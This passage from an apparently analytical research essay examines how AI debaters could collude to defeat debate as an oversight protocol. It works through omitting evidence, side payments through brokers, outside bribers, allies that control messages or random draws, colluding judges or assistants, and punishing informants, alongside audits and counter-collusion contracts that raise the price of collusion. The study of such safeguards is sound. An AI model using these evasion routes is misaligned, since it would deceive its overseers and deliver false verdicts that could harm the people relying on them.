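Under two assumptions, the principal cannot solve the problem by changing the rule for deciding or for paying the debaters. The first is that the pair can produce any transcript whether or not the software is safe. The second is that the pair's total payoff from a transcript, including payments and outside stakes, does not depend on whether the software is safe.

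Let W(m) be that total for a transcript m. If m* maximizes W when the software is safe, it also maximizes W when the software is unsafe, so the pair sends m* in both cases. The judge sees the same transcript and gives each verdict with the same probability, so the verdict contains no information about whether the software is safe. If 70 per cent of such programs are safe, the principal is right at most 70 per cent of the time, which she could achieve without a debate by always answering "safe".

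The argument doesn't cover the case where several transcripts are equally good for the pair, because the pair may then choose between them based on the truth. A constant-sum debate without outside stakes depends on this case, since honest play is one of many best choices. But if the pair has any stake in one of the verdicts, those choices are no longer equally good.

Changing the payments cannot help as long as they depend only on the transcript and the verdict, because the change only affects which verdict the principal gets for every program. Suppose she distrusts the verdict "safe" and pays the debaters a total of 4 for it and 10 for "not safe". The pair will then obtain "not safe" for every program if they value "safe" at less than 6, and "safe" for every program if they value it at more than 6.

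She can learn something only if one of the assumptions fails. The first fails if the debaters have evidence they cannot forge. The second fails if she can make the payments depend on the truth, for example through an audit.

Irving and colleagues tested debate with evidence of this kind, using images of handwritten digits. The judge saw only six pixels of each image, which the debaters chose but could not lie about. When the pixels were picked at random instead, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose them and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time. But one player in every game was honest and chose three of the six pixels, whereas a colluding pair would choose all six.

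Debaters can leave out evidence even when they cannot forge it. In a simple model from Kovařík and Carey, the debaters take turns revealing facts that the judge can verify. If each debater has at least as many turns as there are facts the answer depends on, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all the relevant facts alone.

Suppose a program is safe only if both of its modules work, and the judge believes that each works independently with probability 0.9. The second module is in fact broken, and each debater has two turns. An honest debater reveals the state of both modules, and the judge concludes that the program is unsafe. A colluding pair reveals that the first module works and adds three irrelevant facts. The judge's estimate that the program is safe rises from 0.81 to 0.9, although everything the debaters revealed is true. A judge who placed the burden of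 proof on the side claiming safety would ask why nobody mentioned the second module, but the judge in this model does not.

### From PSPACE to NP

Collusion also reduces the range of questions that a debate can settle. In the proof by Irving and colleagues, a claim is true if Alice has a first statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. In symbols, with x₀, x₁ and so on for the statements and H for the judge's decision, this is

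∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With a polynomial number of alternating statements, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE.

If Bob wants the judge to accept as well, he no longer tries every reply that might defeat Alice. He picks one that helps her, and each ∀ becomes an ∃:

∃x₀ ∃x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The pair can now win acceptance whenever at least one transcript would persuade the judge. A deterministic judge, who always reacts to the same transcript in the same way, is safe from them only if no false claim has such a transcript. Any transcript that persuades her is then a proof that she can check in polynomial time. The questions whose "yes" answers have such proofs form the class NP. Irving and colleagues associate NP with a single agent trained on a judge's approval, and a pair that colludes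 perfectly is in effect a single agent.

If the pair might want either verdict, the judge needs checkable proofs of both "yes" and "no", which restricts her further, to problems in both NP and the class coNP. Complexity theorists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

A board game illustrates what a judge loses when debaters collude. Two strong players can show a novice whether the first player has a forced win from a given position by playing it out. But if the second player loses on purpose, the game shows only that the first player can win, not that the win is forced. Without an opponent who is trying to win, the novice would have to check every possible reply to be sure.

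### Random challenges to a single prover

A judge who can ask unpredictable questions may avoid this loss. In an interactive proof, one untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier who chooses some challenges at random. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check any problem in PSPACE this way (IP = PSPACE). The theorem allows for a single prover who may lie about everything, so it also covers two debaters who collude on everything.

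A simple test shows the role of chance. Suppose the prover claims that two complicated polynomials, both of degree at most 10, always give the same value. The verifier picks one of a thousand numbers at random and evaluates both polynomials there. If the polynomials differ, they can agree on at most 10 of the thousand numbers, so a false claim passes at most 1 per cent of the time. The prover has to make the claim before it learns the number. Shamir's protocol translates a whole computation into polynomials and applies a series of such tests.

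The translation requires a precise description of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their work on doubly-efficient debate that IP = PSPACE does not hold in general when the computation consults a black box, which one can question but not look inside. They and other theorists use a black box to model human judgment. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that the classical methods could be adapted, because that would require something like the code that implements a person's judgment.

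*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the second debater as a way around this obstacle, because the PSPACE result for debate still holds with a black box. The principal therefore depends most on rivalry between the debaters, and collusion does the most damage, when the question depends on human judgment.

Chen and colleagues look for cases in which one prover is enough. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method works for every computation with a black box. If a single wrong answer from the black box can change the result, the verifier would have to check every answer. But suppose the computation is robust, so that the result stays the same if up to 5 per cent of the human judgments are wrong. A false result then requires more than 5 per cent of them to be wrong, and a verifier who checks 60 at random has a less than 5 per cent chance of finding no errors.

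The prover must also show that it asked the right questions, and this takes up much of the construction. Chen and colleagues also obtain a single-prover protocol for black boxes that behave like low-degree polynomials.

The protocol of Li and colleagues can be read in a similar way, although they present it as a debate. An honest Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's subclaims are false. He calculates how sensitive her conclusion is and draws a subclaim using probabilities from that calculation. A principal who can do this herself doesn't need Bob, and without him there is no pair of debaters who could collude.

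With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 runs are enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If Alice splits each claim into 99 parts, checking everything would take almost a million judgments. The method fails for arguments that one wrong step can overturn. Li and colleagues prove that, with black-box judgments, no protocol of this kind can avoid work that grows as ρ^d, even if Bob is honest.

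### The dispute over zero-sum scoring

A defender of debate may reply that zero-sum scoring already prevents collusion, because whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both debaters for honest behaviour because of the risk of collusion. They argue that nobody can define honesty in advance, so two debaters rewarded for appearing honest could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false.

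The reply is correct about the protocol's own payments. Suppose a principal pays each debater 6 if they agree and otherwise pays 10 to the winner. Debaters who agree on any answer, true or false, get 12 between them instead of 10, so they have a reason to collude even without an outside stake. The proof of weak collusion-proofness shows that constant-sum scoring removes that reason.

Some researchers want to give up zero-sum scoring for reasons unrelated to collusion. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that dishonest debaters in competitive debates invent evidence and use an overconfident tone to mislead the judge. It proposes rewarding each debater for the information its messages add about the correct answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that making debaters opponents can be worse for learning than having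 them cooperate, and that learning through debate is very sensitive to errors in the judge's feedback.

The impossibility argument would not apply to rewards for real information, because the debaters' payoffs would then depend on the truth. But a principal can calculate such rewards only for questions whose answers she already knows. For other questions she would have to use a substitute, such as the judge's confidence, and both debaters would then gain from a confident false verdict. Neither paper's argument for cooperation shows that cooperation would continue if the debaters shared an outside stake.

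Scoring determines only the payments, which weakens the reply. To conclude that the debaters will not collude, one must also assume that they want nothing except those payments, or that they cannot compensate each other. Chen and colleagues list proper incentives among the assumptions of debate that may not be realistic.

Irving and colleagues describe a case in which the game stops being zero-sum. A sufficiently capable debater might hack the debate software so that both debaters win forever. They answer that the opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but they remain uneasy about relying on this. An opponent that also expects to win forever would have little reason to report it.

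A debater with a large enough stake in a wrong verdict will help bring it about without any agreement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes instructions for a misaligned debater whose only goal is to mislead the judge about an opponent's solution. The debater is told to invent a flaw if the solution is correct and to defend the solution if it is wrong. In the second case, both debaters argue for the same false answer without having agreed to. In the numerical example, a true-side debater with a personal stake above 10 would likewise concede without being asked.

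## Adding a third agent who colludes

The harm a third colluding agent does depends on its role. It may enforce the debaters' deal, pay for it, help one debater, decide the verdict or be a debater itself. We can measure the harm in each case with the numerical example, where the prize is 10 and the true side wins an honest debate with probability 0.8. The true side therefore expects 8 and the false side expects 2. The false side also gains b from outside the debate if the verdict is false.

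### A broker who enforces the deal

Suppose the debaters want to trade a concession for money, but neither trusts the other. If the false side pays first, the true side can keep the money and still argue to win, and if the true side concedes first, the false side can refuse to pay. Without a way to enforce the trade, they have no deal, and the true side concedes only if its own stake in a false verdict exceeds 10.

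A broker solves this problem by holding the money. The false side deposits 8.10, and the broker pays it to the true side once that side concedes. The debaters can then compensate each other, so the collusion threshold falls from 10 to zero. The broker does not need to have a stake in the verdict or understand the question.

A broker who charges a fee raises the threshold a little. The debaters jointly gain 0.8b, where b is the stake, so a fee of 0.40 deters them if b is 0.5 or less.

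Keeping the transcript secret does not stop the broker either. A broker who sees only the verdict can offer the true side 8.10 if the verdict is false, and ask for a deposit of 2, which the broker keeps if the verdict is true. Arguing to win then brings the true side 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 8.10 = 8.02, less than the 8.10 it gets by conceding. Without the deposit, arguing to win would bring 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8.10 = 9.62, and the true side would do better not to concede.

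Adding a broker changes nothing in the theoretical model, because the side-contract designer already enforces agreements. But a broker matters to a principal who was relying on the debaters' distrust of each other.

With a broker, the pair delivers whichever verdict is worth more to them jointly. This can help the principal. Suppose a false verdict would bring the false side 1, but the true side would lose 3, perhaps in reputation. The false side expects 2.2 from an honest debate and will concede for any payment above that, while the true side will pay up to 2.6 for the concession. They make the deal, so the verdict is always correct.

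### A payer from outside

The stake may also belong to someone outside the debate. Suppose a software vendor gains B if the judge wrongly declares its program safe. It can pay the true side slightly more than 8 to concede, which raises the probability of a false verdict by 0.8. The bribe is worthwhile only if B exceeds 8/0.8 = 10.

This deal leaves out the false side, which now wins the whole prize and gains 8 without paying for it. A vendor who talks to both debaters can ask for most of that gain. The false side pays 7.90, the vendor adds 0.20, and the true side receives 8.10. Each debater ends up 0.10 better off, and the vendor profits if B exceeds 0.25. With smaller margins, the threshold again approaches zero. The principal is therefore much safer if the vendor can reach only one debater.

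She is also safer if the vendor does not know the truth. Suppose 70 per cent of such programs are safe, and the vendor can bribe only the debater who argues "not safe". This debater expects to earn 2 if the program is safe and 8 if it is unsafe, and will concede for that amount. An offer of 2 therefore buys a concession only when the program is safe, where it makes a correct verdict certain. Raising the offer to 8 costs the vendor another 6 when the program is safe and 8 when it is not, or 6.6 on average. It also raises the probability of a false verdict by 0.8 in the 30 per cent of cases where the program is unsafe, which is worth 0.24B to the vendor. The higher offer is therefore better for the vendor only if B exceeds 27.5.

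The proof that a constant-sum debate is weakly collusion-proof also fails when there is outside money, because the proof requires side payments to cancel out. Counting the vendor as a member of the coalition makes the payments cancel out again, but the coalition's total then includes B and is no longer constant.

Che and Kim allow a coalition to raise money from outside. Nearly all their results still hold if the side payments cancel out only on average. A lender who breaks even on average meets that condition, but a vendor who spends money to obtain a false verdict does not.

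### An ally of one debater

Suppose the false side has an ally, such as another AI system that drafts its arguments, while the true side and the judge stay out of the coalition. An honest-debater guarantee holds whatever the opponent does, so it covers this case as long as the ally can act only through the false side's statements. The false side could then have done alone anything the two do together. If the 0.8 in the example is a guarantee, the verdict is still false at most one time in five.

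If the true side's 0.8 chance of winning holds only between equal debaters, an ally of the false side can lower it. If the ally lowers it to 0.6, the false side's expected prize rises from 2 to 4, so an ally that costs less than 2 is worth hiring even without an outside stake. Constant-sum payments do not prevent this, because the true side, which bears the loss, is outside the coalition. Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to win even in situations that favour a weaker opponent. They suggest modelling unequal debaters as the same algorithm run with different amounts of computation, and an ally in effect gives one debater more computation.

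Producing more arguments should help the false side less. Under Irving and colleagues' proposed rules, a debater only has to point out a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, so an ally who drafts fifty arguments also gives the true side fifty chances to find one. However, they acknowledge that a judge may still believe a convincing argument after the other debater has refuted a weaker one. They suggest that debaters could state how confident they are in each point.

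#### Whether the honest debater can find the flaw

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires honesty to be the equilibrium strategy even for debaters with realistic limits on computation. A third agent who colludes with one debater relaxes those limits for that debater only, and how much this matters depends on the protocol.

Doubly-efficient debate already allows for an opponent with unlimited computing power, so a powerful ally makes no difference. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice's ally also does not reduce the minimum probability that Bob exposes a false claim. Bob's probabilities come from a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which he can solve without knowing which of Alice's subclaims are false.

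Prover-estimator debate is more vulnerable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with a debater who claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false without revealing a factor. Suppose the prover divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the estimator cannot tell which, so it gives each a probability of 0.9 of being true. If the prover cannot tell either, it cannot exploit the estimator's ignorance.

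But an ally who created the number by multiplying two primes knows its factors. The prover can then select the false subclaim and say that 0.9 is too high. If this is the final round and the judge finds the subclaim false, the prover earns 0.9, even though its original answer was wrong.

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues rules this out by letting the estimator query the prover's strategy at each step of its computation. The estimator could find which subclaim the prover would select and lower the probability it assigns to that subclaim. When the prover has an ally, its strategy includes the ally's contribution, so the estimator must be able to query that too. A principal who gives the estimator access to the prover but not to the ally loses the guarantee. If the ally doubles the compute needed to run the prover, every query also takes the estimator twice as much compute.

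#### Messages, random draws and private access

The guarantee also fails if the ally can interfere with the debate. In the version of doubly-efficient debate that Holland and colleagues describe, the verifier checks an estimate only if the opponent objects to it, and otherwise accepts the final entry of the computation as the answer. An ally who runs the communication channel could delete the true side's objection to a false estimate. The false side would then win without paying the true side anything, for a gain of 8 + 0.8b, which is positive even without an outside stake.

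Control over random draws is just as useful. In the earlier example with published papers, a random draw exposes Alice about 26 per cent of the time. If an ally runs the random number generator and tells her in advance that Bob will draw the twelfth paper on her list, she can put a supporting paper there and never be caught. Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify trusted randomness for this reason or a similar one. Doubly-efficient debate does not need a trusted generator, because the honest debater contributes its own random number.

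Finally, the ally must not be able to speak to the judge privately. The true side cannot answer an argument it has not seen, and an ally who can speak to the judge in private can also offer a bribe.

### A judge or judge's assistant who colludes

If the judge colludes with the false side, the arguments no longer affect the verdict. Guaranteeing a false verdict raises the false side's expected payoff from 2 + 0.2b to 10 + b, so the false side will pay the judge up to 8 + 0.8b. Even without an outside stake (b = 0), the judge and the false side have 8 to share, and the true side bears the loss.

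The true side would pay an otherwise honest judge no more than 2 to make a correct verdict certain, since it already expects 8 of the 10. The false side has more to gain from a bribe because it would probably lose without one.

This kind of collusion may not need a broker. Kovařík and Carey point out that debaters who try to bribe or coerce the judge do not have to be able to carry out their promises and threats, as long as the judge believes they can.

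As with Tirole's supervisor, the principal can deter the judge by making a false verdict cost him more than the largest bribe. If b is 20, he must expect to lose more than 24. But she can impose that loss only if someone outside the coalition can discover that the verdict was false. Extra rounds of debate do not help, because the same judge would evaluate them.

#### An honest judge with a dishonest assistant

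An honest judge may still depend on an assistant. In Holland and colleagues' protocol, the verifier settles an objection by drawing 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed step, where d is at least 150 times a measure of how sensitive the computation is to errors. If that measure is 1, the formula gives more than 19 million samples, each of them a separate judgment when the step depends on human judgment. A less cautious calculation might require far fewer, but a principal would probably still use an AI system trained to imitate human judges. If that system colludes with the dishonest debater, the honest debater can object to the right step and still lose.

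A colluding assistant may not have to lie often. Li and colleagues prove their theorem for a debate in which Alice loses if her last answer differs from the human judgment. In the example with the papers, an assistant who supplies this judgment needs to lie only when Bob draws one of the 17 papers that Alice has wrongly listed as supporting the claim, which happens about three times in 12 debates. With an honest assistant, the 12 debates would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing Alice. If the assistant colludes, a principal who rechecks one in ten of its answers has only about a 27 per cent chance of finding a lie.

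#### Why a biased monitor is easier to control

A monitor with interests of its own can still be useful. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study a weak monitor who regulates a strong actor. The right action equals some number between 0 and 1 that only the actor observes. The actor prefers an action that differs from the right one by an amount the monitor knows. The monitor chooses the actor's rewards from a menu the principal writes, and the honest choice exactly cancels the actor's bias.

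A biased monitor may want to leave some of the actor's bias in place. To discourage this, the principal adds extreme actions to the menu, which the actor will take only if the monitor has been dishonest. Suppose the monitor would like every action to be 0.5 too high, and the extreme action is 3. If the monitor understates the actor's bias by 0.5, it gains 0.125 on average from the actions it has shifted in its favour. But whenever the right action is above 0.5, the actor now chooses 3, which lowers the monitor's payoff by 1.42 on average. The monitor therefore does best by being honest, and the principal needs to know only an upper limit on its bias.

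This result assumes that the monitor and the actor act separately. With a side contract, the monitor could pay the actor to choose 1 instead of 3. In the example, the change would raise the monitor's payoff by 1.5 and lower the actor's by only 0.5. The principal could then no longer count on the punishment, though whether the monitor would gain from being dishonest depends on the rest of the reward schedule.

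### A third debater

A third debater can join the coalition or expose it. If all three collude and the protocol pays them a fixed total of 10, the argument from the two-debater case applies unchanged, and the threshold is again zero.

The outcome is different if the third debater stays out of the collusion and may take over either side before the verdict becomes final. It can then win the prize of 10. If the true side has agreed to concede, the third debater takes its place and wins with probability 0.8. The two colluders together get 2 + 0.2b, instead of the 10 + 0.2b they would get by debating honestly. They lose 8 without making a false verdict any more likely, so no stake could make their plan worthwhile.

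The rule must cover more than open concessions, since the side defending the true answer could otherwise evade it by arguing badly. The third debater must also know enough to find the flaw, and the judge must be honest.

To succeed, the colluders would also need the third debater. It earns nothing when the other two debate honestly, so it may sign for a very small payment. But once the true side has conceded, it can earn 8 by breaking the agreement, so the side contract must make a breach cost more than 8.

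#### Majority votes and checks

If the judge sides with the majority, two colluders can outvote one honest debater, so the judge needs another way to settle the disagreement.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes such a method for a learner who must choose the better of two models. In the paper's motivating example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest version of the method, the learner sends a sample of cases to two provers, who report what each model predicts and what the right answer is. If the reports differ, the learner needs to check only one disputed value, and from then on relies on the prover who got it right.

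The guarantee assumes that at least one prover follows the protocol. Canetti and colleagues add that such protocols often seem to work even when both provers are strategic, as long as their goals are opposed. Two colluding provers can submit identical false reports, so the learner has no disagreement to check.

If two provers collude and a third is honest, the third's reports will differ from theirs, and the learner can check a disputed value and drop whoever was wrong. If the remaining provers still disagree, she checks another value. Each check removes at least one dishonest prover, so she needs at most two checks, even though the colluders are in the majority.

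The principal does not have to choose the honest party in advance. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (2022)* describes blockchain protocols in which one party announces the result of a computation and honest parties have a limited time to challenge it. In the simplest version, a challenge makes the blockchain repeat the whole computation. Colluders who do not know who might challenge them cannot be sure they have recruited every potential challenger. But this protection works only if an honest party notices the error in time and a referee outside the coalition can settle the challenge.

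### Whether Che and Kim's result rescues three debaters

Che and Kim's result for three or more agents with correlated types does not apply to three colluding debaters who all know the answer, because the rank condition it relies on fails for them, as one can check by hand.

Suppose again that 70 per cent of programs are safe. Each debater reports S for "safe" or N for "not safe", so NSS means that debater 1 reports "not safe" and the other two report "safe". There are eight combinations of reports. Each debater's table covers the case where the other two debaters are honest, and has four rows, one for each combination of the true answer and that debater's report. Because everyone knows the answer, each row has only one nonzero entry.

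| Debater | True answer | Debater's report | Column with the non-zero entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | S | SSS | 0.7 |
| 1 | Safe | N | NSS | 0.7 |
| 1 | Not safe | N | NNN | 0.3 |
| 1 | Not safe | S | SNN | 0.3 |
| 2 | Safe | S | SSS | 0.7 |
| 2 | Safe | N | SNS | 0.7 |
| 2 | Not safe | N | NNN | 0.3 |
| 2 | Not safe | S | NSN | 0.3 |

Each debater's four rows use four different columns, so each table has rank 4. The condition requires the two tables together to have rank 4 + 4 − 1 = 7. But the rows for SSS and NNN appear in both tables, so together they have only six different rows, and their combined rank is 6. By symmetry, the condition fails for every pair of debaters.

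Adding more debaters would not help. With four or ten, the row where everyone truthfully says "safe" and the row where everyone truthfully says "not safe" would still appear in both tables, and the rank would still be 6.

The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary, so when it fails, one also has to look at the payments. Suppose the principal values installing the program at 30 and not installing it at 10, and pays the debaters a total of 10 either way. If they are honest, she keeps 20 when the program is safe and 0 when it is not, for an average of 14.

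Che and Kim's construction would have to leave her with 14 every time, so the debaters would receive 16 in total for a safe program and pay her 4 for an unsafe one. But the construction must also preserve each honest debater's average payment, given what that debater knows. These debaters know whether the program is safe and expect the others to be honest, so each debater's average is just the payment for that case. The total therefore has to stay at 10 in both cases, which contradicts the first requirement. If she tried to charge them 4 for an unsafe program anyway, they would know beforehand that they would lose money and would refuse to take part.

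The contradiction disappears if the principal values both decisions equally, but then she has no reason to hold a debate.

The figures of 30 and 10 also don't account for whether the program is safe, which affects the value of installing it. Suppose the principal could somehow make the payments of 16 and −4 work, and all three debaters called an unsafe program safe. Under the construction, she would keep the promised 30 − 16 = 14. But if installing the program did 100 worth of damage, she would lose 100 + 16 = 116.

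Che and Kim's theorem on subgroups does not protect an honest third debater from the other two, because it requires independent types. They conjecture that a version of it holds for correlated types when at least three agents collude, but do not prove it.

### Conditions for a truthful verdict

In the following table, a verdict counts as truthful if it is correct at least as often as in an honest debate, which is 80 per cent of the time in the example. The thresholds assume that colluders can compensate one another at no cost.

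| Role of the third agent | Who colludes | Collusion threshold in the example | What a truthful verdict requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Both debaters, through the broker | 0, or the broker's fee divided by 0.8 | The debaters' combined stake does not favour a false verdict by more than the threshold |
| Outside payer | Payer and true side | 10 | The payer's stake is no more than 10 |
| Outside payer | Payer and both debaters | 0 | The coalition's combined stake does not favour a false verdict |
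| Ally | Ally and false side | None, if the honest-debater guarantee holds | The true side can find the flaw, and the ally cannot alter messages, control random draws or reach the judge privately |
| Judge or assistant | Judge or assistant and false side | Collusion pays even without a stake | A check outside the coalition makes a false verdict cost more than 8 + 0.8b |
| Third debater | All three debaters | 0 | The debaters' combined stake does not favour a false verdict |
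| Third debater who stays out | The other two debaters | None, if the third debater wins as often as the true side would have | The third debater can find the flaw and speak before the verdict is final, and the judge is honest |

When the threshold is zero and the colluders have no stake, they are indifferent between an honest debate and a false verdict. In the table, they are then assumed to choose the honest debate.

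## Raising the price of collusion in a debate

In the numerical example, any outside stake b in a false verdict gives debaters who can compensate each other a reason to collude, so their collusion threshold is zero. To raise the threshold, the principal has to penalize the pair for false verdicts or make such verdicts harder to obtain. Either way, she needs something the debaters do not control, such as an audit or evidence they cannot forge.

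### Audits

Suppose an expert re-examines some verdicts after the debate and exposes a false verdict with probability 0.05. If a false verdict is exposed, the debaters pay fines of 40 in total, so each false verdict costs them 0.05 × 40 = 2 on average. Collusion raises the probability of a false verdict by 0.8, so on average it brings the pair 0.8b from outside and costs them 1.6 in fines. This is worthwhile only if b exceeds 2.

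In general, if audits expose a false verdict with probability a and the fines add up to F,

collusion threshold = aF.

Audits can also mistakenly lead to a fine after a correct verdict. If this happens with probability e, debaters risk a fine even when they don't collude, so the threshold falls to (a − e)F. With e = 0.01, it is 1.6 instead of 2.

The formula follows the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the likelihood and severity of punishment. The LessWrong post *alignment as equilibrium design* takes this "Rational Offender" model as its starting point for aligning AI systems through incentives and correction.

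If an audit costs 100 and always finds the truth, auditing one debate in twenty costs the principal 5 per debate. She could halve this cost by doubling the fine and auditing half as often, because deterrence depends only on the probability of an audit multiplied by the fine.

If the debaters collude perfectly, the debate does not raise the threshold of 2, which comes entirely from the audit. A single AI system that gave the verdict alone, under the same audit and fine, would also lie only if its stake were above 2.

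#### Where the fine goes

The fine must take money out of the coalition. If the principal takes 40 from the winner of a false verdict and gives it to the loser, colluders who can compensate each other still have 10 between them, so the threshold stays at zero. Transferring the prize from one debater to the other doesn't affect them either.

The principal can still choose which debater pays the fine of 40. If the loser pays, a true side that concedes risks paying the fine as well as losing the prize, so the personal stake it would need to concede without compensation rises from 10 to 12. If the winner pays, that stake stays at 10, and the false side has less reason to argue because winning is worth only 8 to it. The threshold for the pair is 2 in both cases. However, charging the loser also punishes debaters who defended the truth as well as they could.

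#### Honest mistakes and limited liability

An honest debate ends in a false verdict one time in five, so honest debaters pay 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in fines on average. At a threshold of 20, they lose an average of 4 from their pay of 10, and at 50 they lose all of it. Above 50, they refuse to take part unless the principal raises their pay. The raise costs her nothing on average because she collects the fines, but the debaters face a large risk. If audits catch one false verdict in twenty, a threshold of 50 requires a fine of 1,000.

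If the debaters can lose no more than the prize, F is at most 10 and the threshold is at most 0.5. To raise the threshold back to 2, the principal would have to catch one false verdict in five or offer a prize of 40.

She could also hold back the prizes from 20 debates and keep all 200 if an audit exposes a false verdict. A pair that colludes in every debate then loses the prizes 64 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for an honest pair. Colluding therefore costs the pair an extra 92 on average and produces 16 more false verdicts, so the threshold is about 92 / 16 = 5.7. This is lower than 0.05 × 200 = 10 because the pair can lose the prizes only once. The scheme is hard on honest debaters, who go unpaid for all 20 debates almost one time in five.

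The debaters could also bribe the auditor. Concealing a false verdict saves them 40, so by the bribe inequality he needs a reward of at least 40 for reporting it, assuming that bribes reach him in full. The debaters must also be unable to predict which verdicts he will check, since otherwise they could collude only in the others. If nobody can establish the truth even after the debate, a is zero and no fine deters collusion.

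### Rewards for exposing a deal

The principal can also try to turn the colluders against each other. Suppose the false side pays the true side 8.10 to concede. The true side takes the money and concedes, but secretly sends the principal the argument that would have won. The principal overturns the verdict, gives the true side the prize and a reward of 5, and fines the false side 20. The true side ends up with 23.10 instead of 8.10, so a false side that expects this will not offer the bribe.

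The reward for exposing a side contract must not be larger than the partner's fine. With a reward of 30 and a fine of 20, two debaters could sign a side contract just to expose it. They would share 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 instead of 10, and could do this in every debate.

Keeping the reward below the fine prevents staged exposures, but then a real exposure never increases the pair's total either. Debaters who can enforce a side contract will therefore agree that an informant forfeits more than he could gain. In the example, a penalty above 15 keeps the debater on the true side quiet. If colluders can bind themselves in every respect, as Laffont and Martimort assume, exposure rewards leave the threshold at zero. The rewards help only if colluders cannot detect a report or cannot punish it.

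A small reward also won't persuade a debater to expose the deal if it has its own reasons to want the false verdict. If its personal stake in that verdict is 30, it would lose 30 by exposing the deal and gain only 15.

#### Counter-collusion contracts for two cloud servers

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents such a scheme for a client who pays two cloud providers to carry out the same computation. The client cannot check the result and only compares the two answers. If they differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. The providers can avoid the work by agreeing on the same wrong answer.

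The scheme uses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. In the "Prisoner's contract", each cloud puts down a deposit that it loses if the third party finds its answer wrong. Part of a cheater's deposit pays the third party, and the rest goes to the honest cloud.

In a made-up example, each cloud's fee is 10, the computation costs 6, the deposit is 35 and the third party charges 25. The clouds then have the following payoffs.

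| First cloud's answer | Second cloud's answer | First cloud's payoff | Second cloud's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 4 | 4 |
| Correct | Wrong | 14 | −35 |
| Wrong | Correct | −35 | 14 |
| The agreed wrong answer | The agreed wrong answer | 10 | 10 |

Each cloud does best by computing correctly, whatever the other does. If the other cloud cheats, an honest answer brings 14 instead of 10. This holds as long as the deposit exceeds the cost of the computation plus the third party's charge, which is 31 here.

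The clouds can defeat this arrangement with a secret smart contract of their own, the "Colluder's contract". The ringleader pays the other cloud, the follower, a bribe of 3. Each puts up another 50, which it loses if it alone fails to give the agreed wrong answer. The ringleader now gets 7 and the follower 13, so both prefer collusion to the 4 each would earn honestly. A follower that computed correctly would earn 14 from the client but lose the 50. The contract enforces itself, and Dong and colleagues found that running it on the Ethereum blockchain cost about 42 cents.

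To break up the coalition, the client offers a "Traitor's contract" to whichever cloud first reports the collusion.

1. The follower waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract. It then signs the Traitor's contract with the client and only afterwards joins the collusion.

2. It delivers the agreed wrong answer in public, so it keeps its 50 and collects the bribe. It sends the client the correct answer separately.

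3. The client calls the third party, who finds that both clouds cheated. Each loses its deposit of 35.

4. The client pays the follower 55, which covers the lost deposit, the normal fee of 10 and a reward of 10.

The follower ends up with 17 after receiving the bribe and covering the cost of the computation, more than the 13 it would get by staying loyal. The ringleader ends up with −38, so neither cloud wants that role, and both compute honestly for a payoff of 4. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only sequential equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which each player also acts sensibly at every point in the game.

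The contract also discourages false alarms and staged exposures. A cloud that reports an honest partner loses 25, the price of the third party's work. Two clouds that staged an exposure would together net 17 − 38 = −21, compared with 8 for honest work.

The scheme's weak point is that the colluders could detect a report and punish it. The ringleader could add a clause that the follower forfeits its 50 if the client calls the third party even though both clouds delivered the agreed answer, since such a call would show that someone had reported the collusion. The follower's gain of 4 from reporting would then become a loss of 46. Dong and colleagues argue that the colluders gain nothing from a further counter-contract, because once the third party steps in, a cloud's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But that holds only for the client's payments, not for payments between the colluders.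 The client could hide informants by also calling the third party at random, but she would then be paying for audits as well.

Another difficulty in debate is that the client calls the third party when the answers differ, but honest debaters with opposing sides always disagree. The third party must also be able to recompute the answer, and the task must have only one answer. Dong and colleagues leave out bribes from outside and suggest a larger deposit where such bribes are a concern. They do not distinguish cheating from honest faults, and they admit that a cloud with many clients would have to tie up a lot of cash in deposits.

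### Tying total pay to the truth

A principal can also accept that the debaters will act as a team and pay the team for the right answer. In a rational proof, a verifier with limited computing power pays a more powerful prover so that the prover earns most by telling the truth. Azar and Micali introduced the idea in 2012 for a single prover. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) extends it to several provers who cooperate to maximise their total payment.

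Their simplest protocol settles a yes-or-no question. If the provers answer "no", they receive 1/2. If they answer "yes", the verifier tests the claim by questioning them separately. The test always accepts a true "yes" and accepts a false one at most a third of the time. The provers receive 1 if the claim passes and nothing if it fails.

| Correct answer | Expected pay for "yes" | Pay for "no" |
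|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| No | At most 1/3 | 1/2 |

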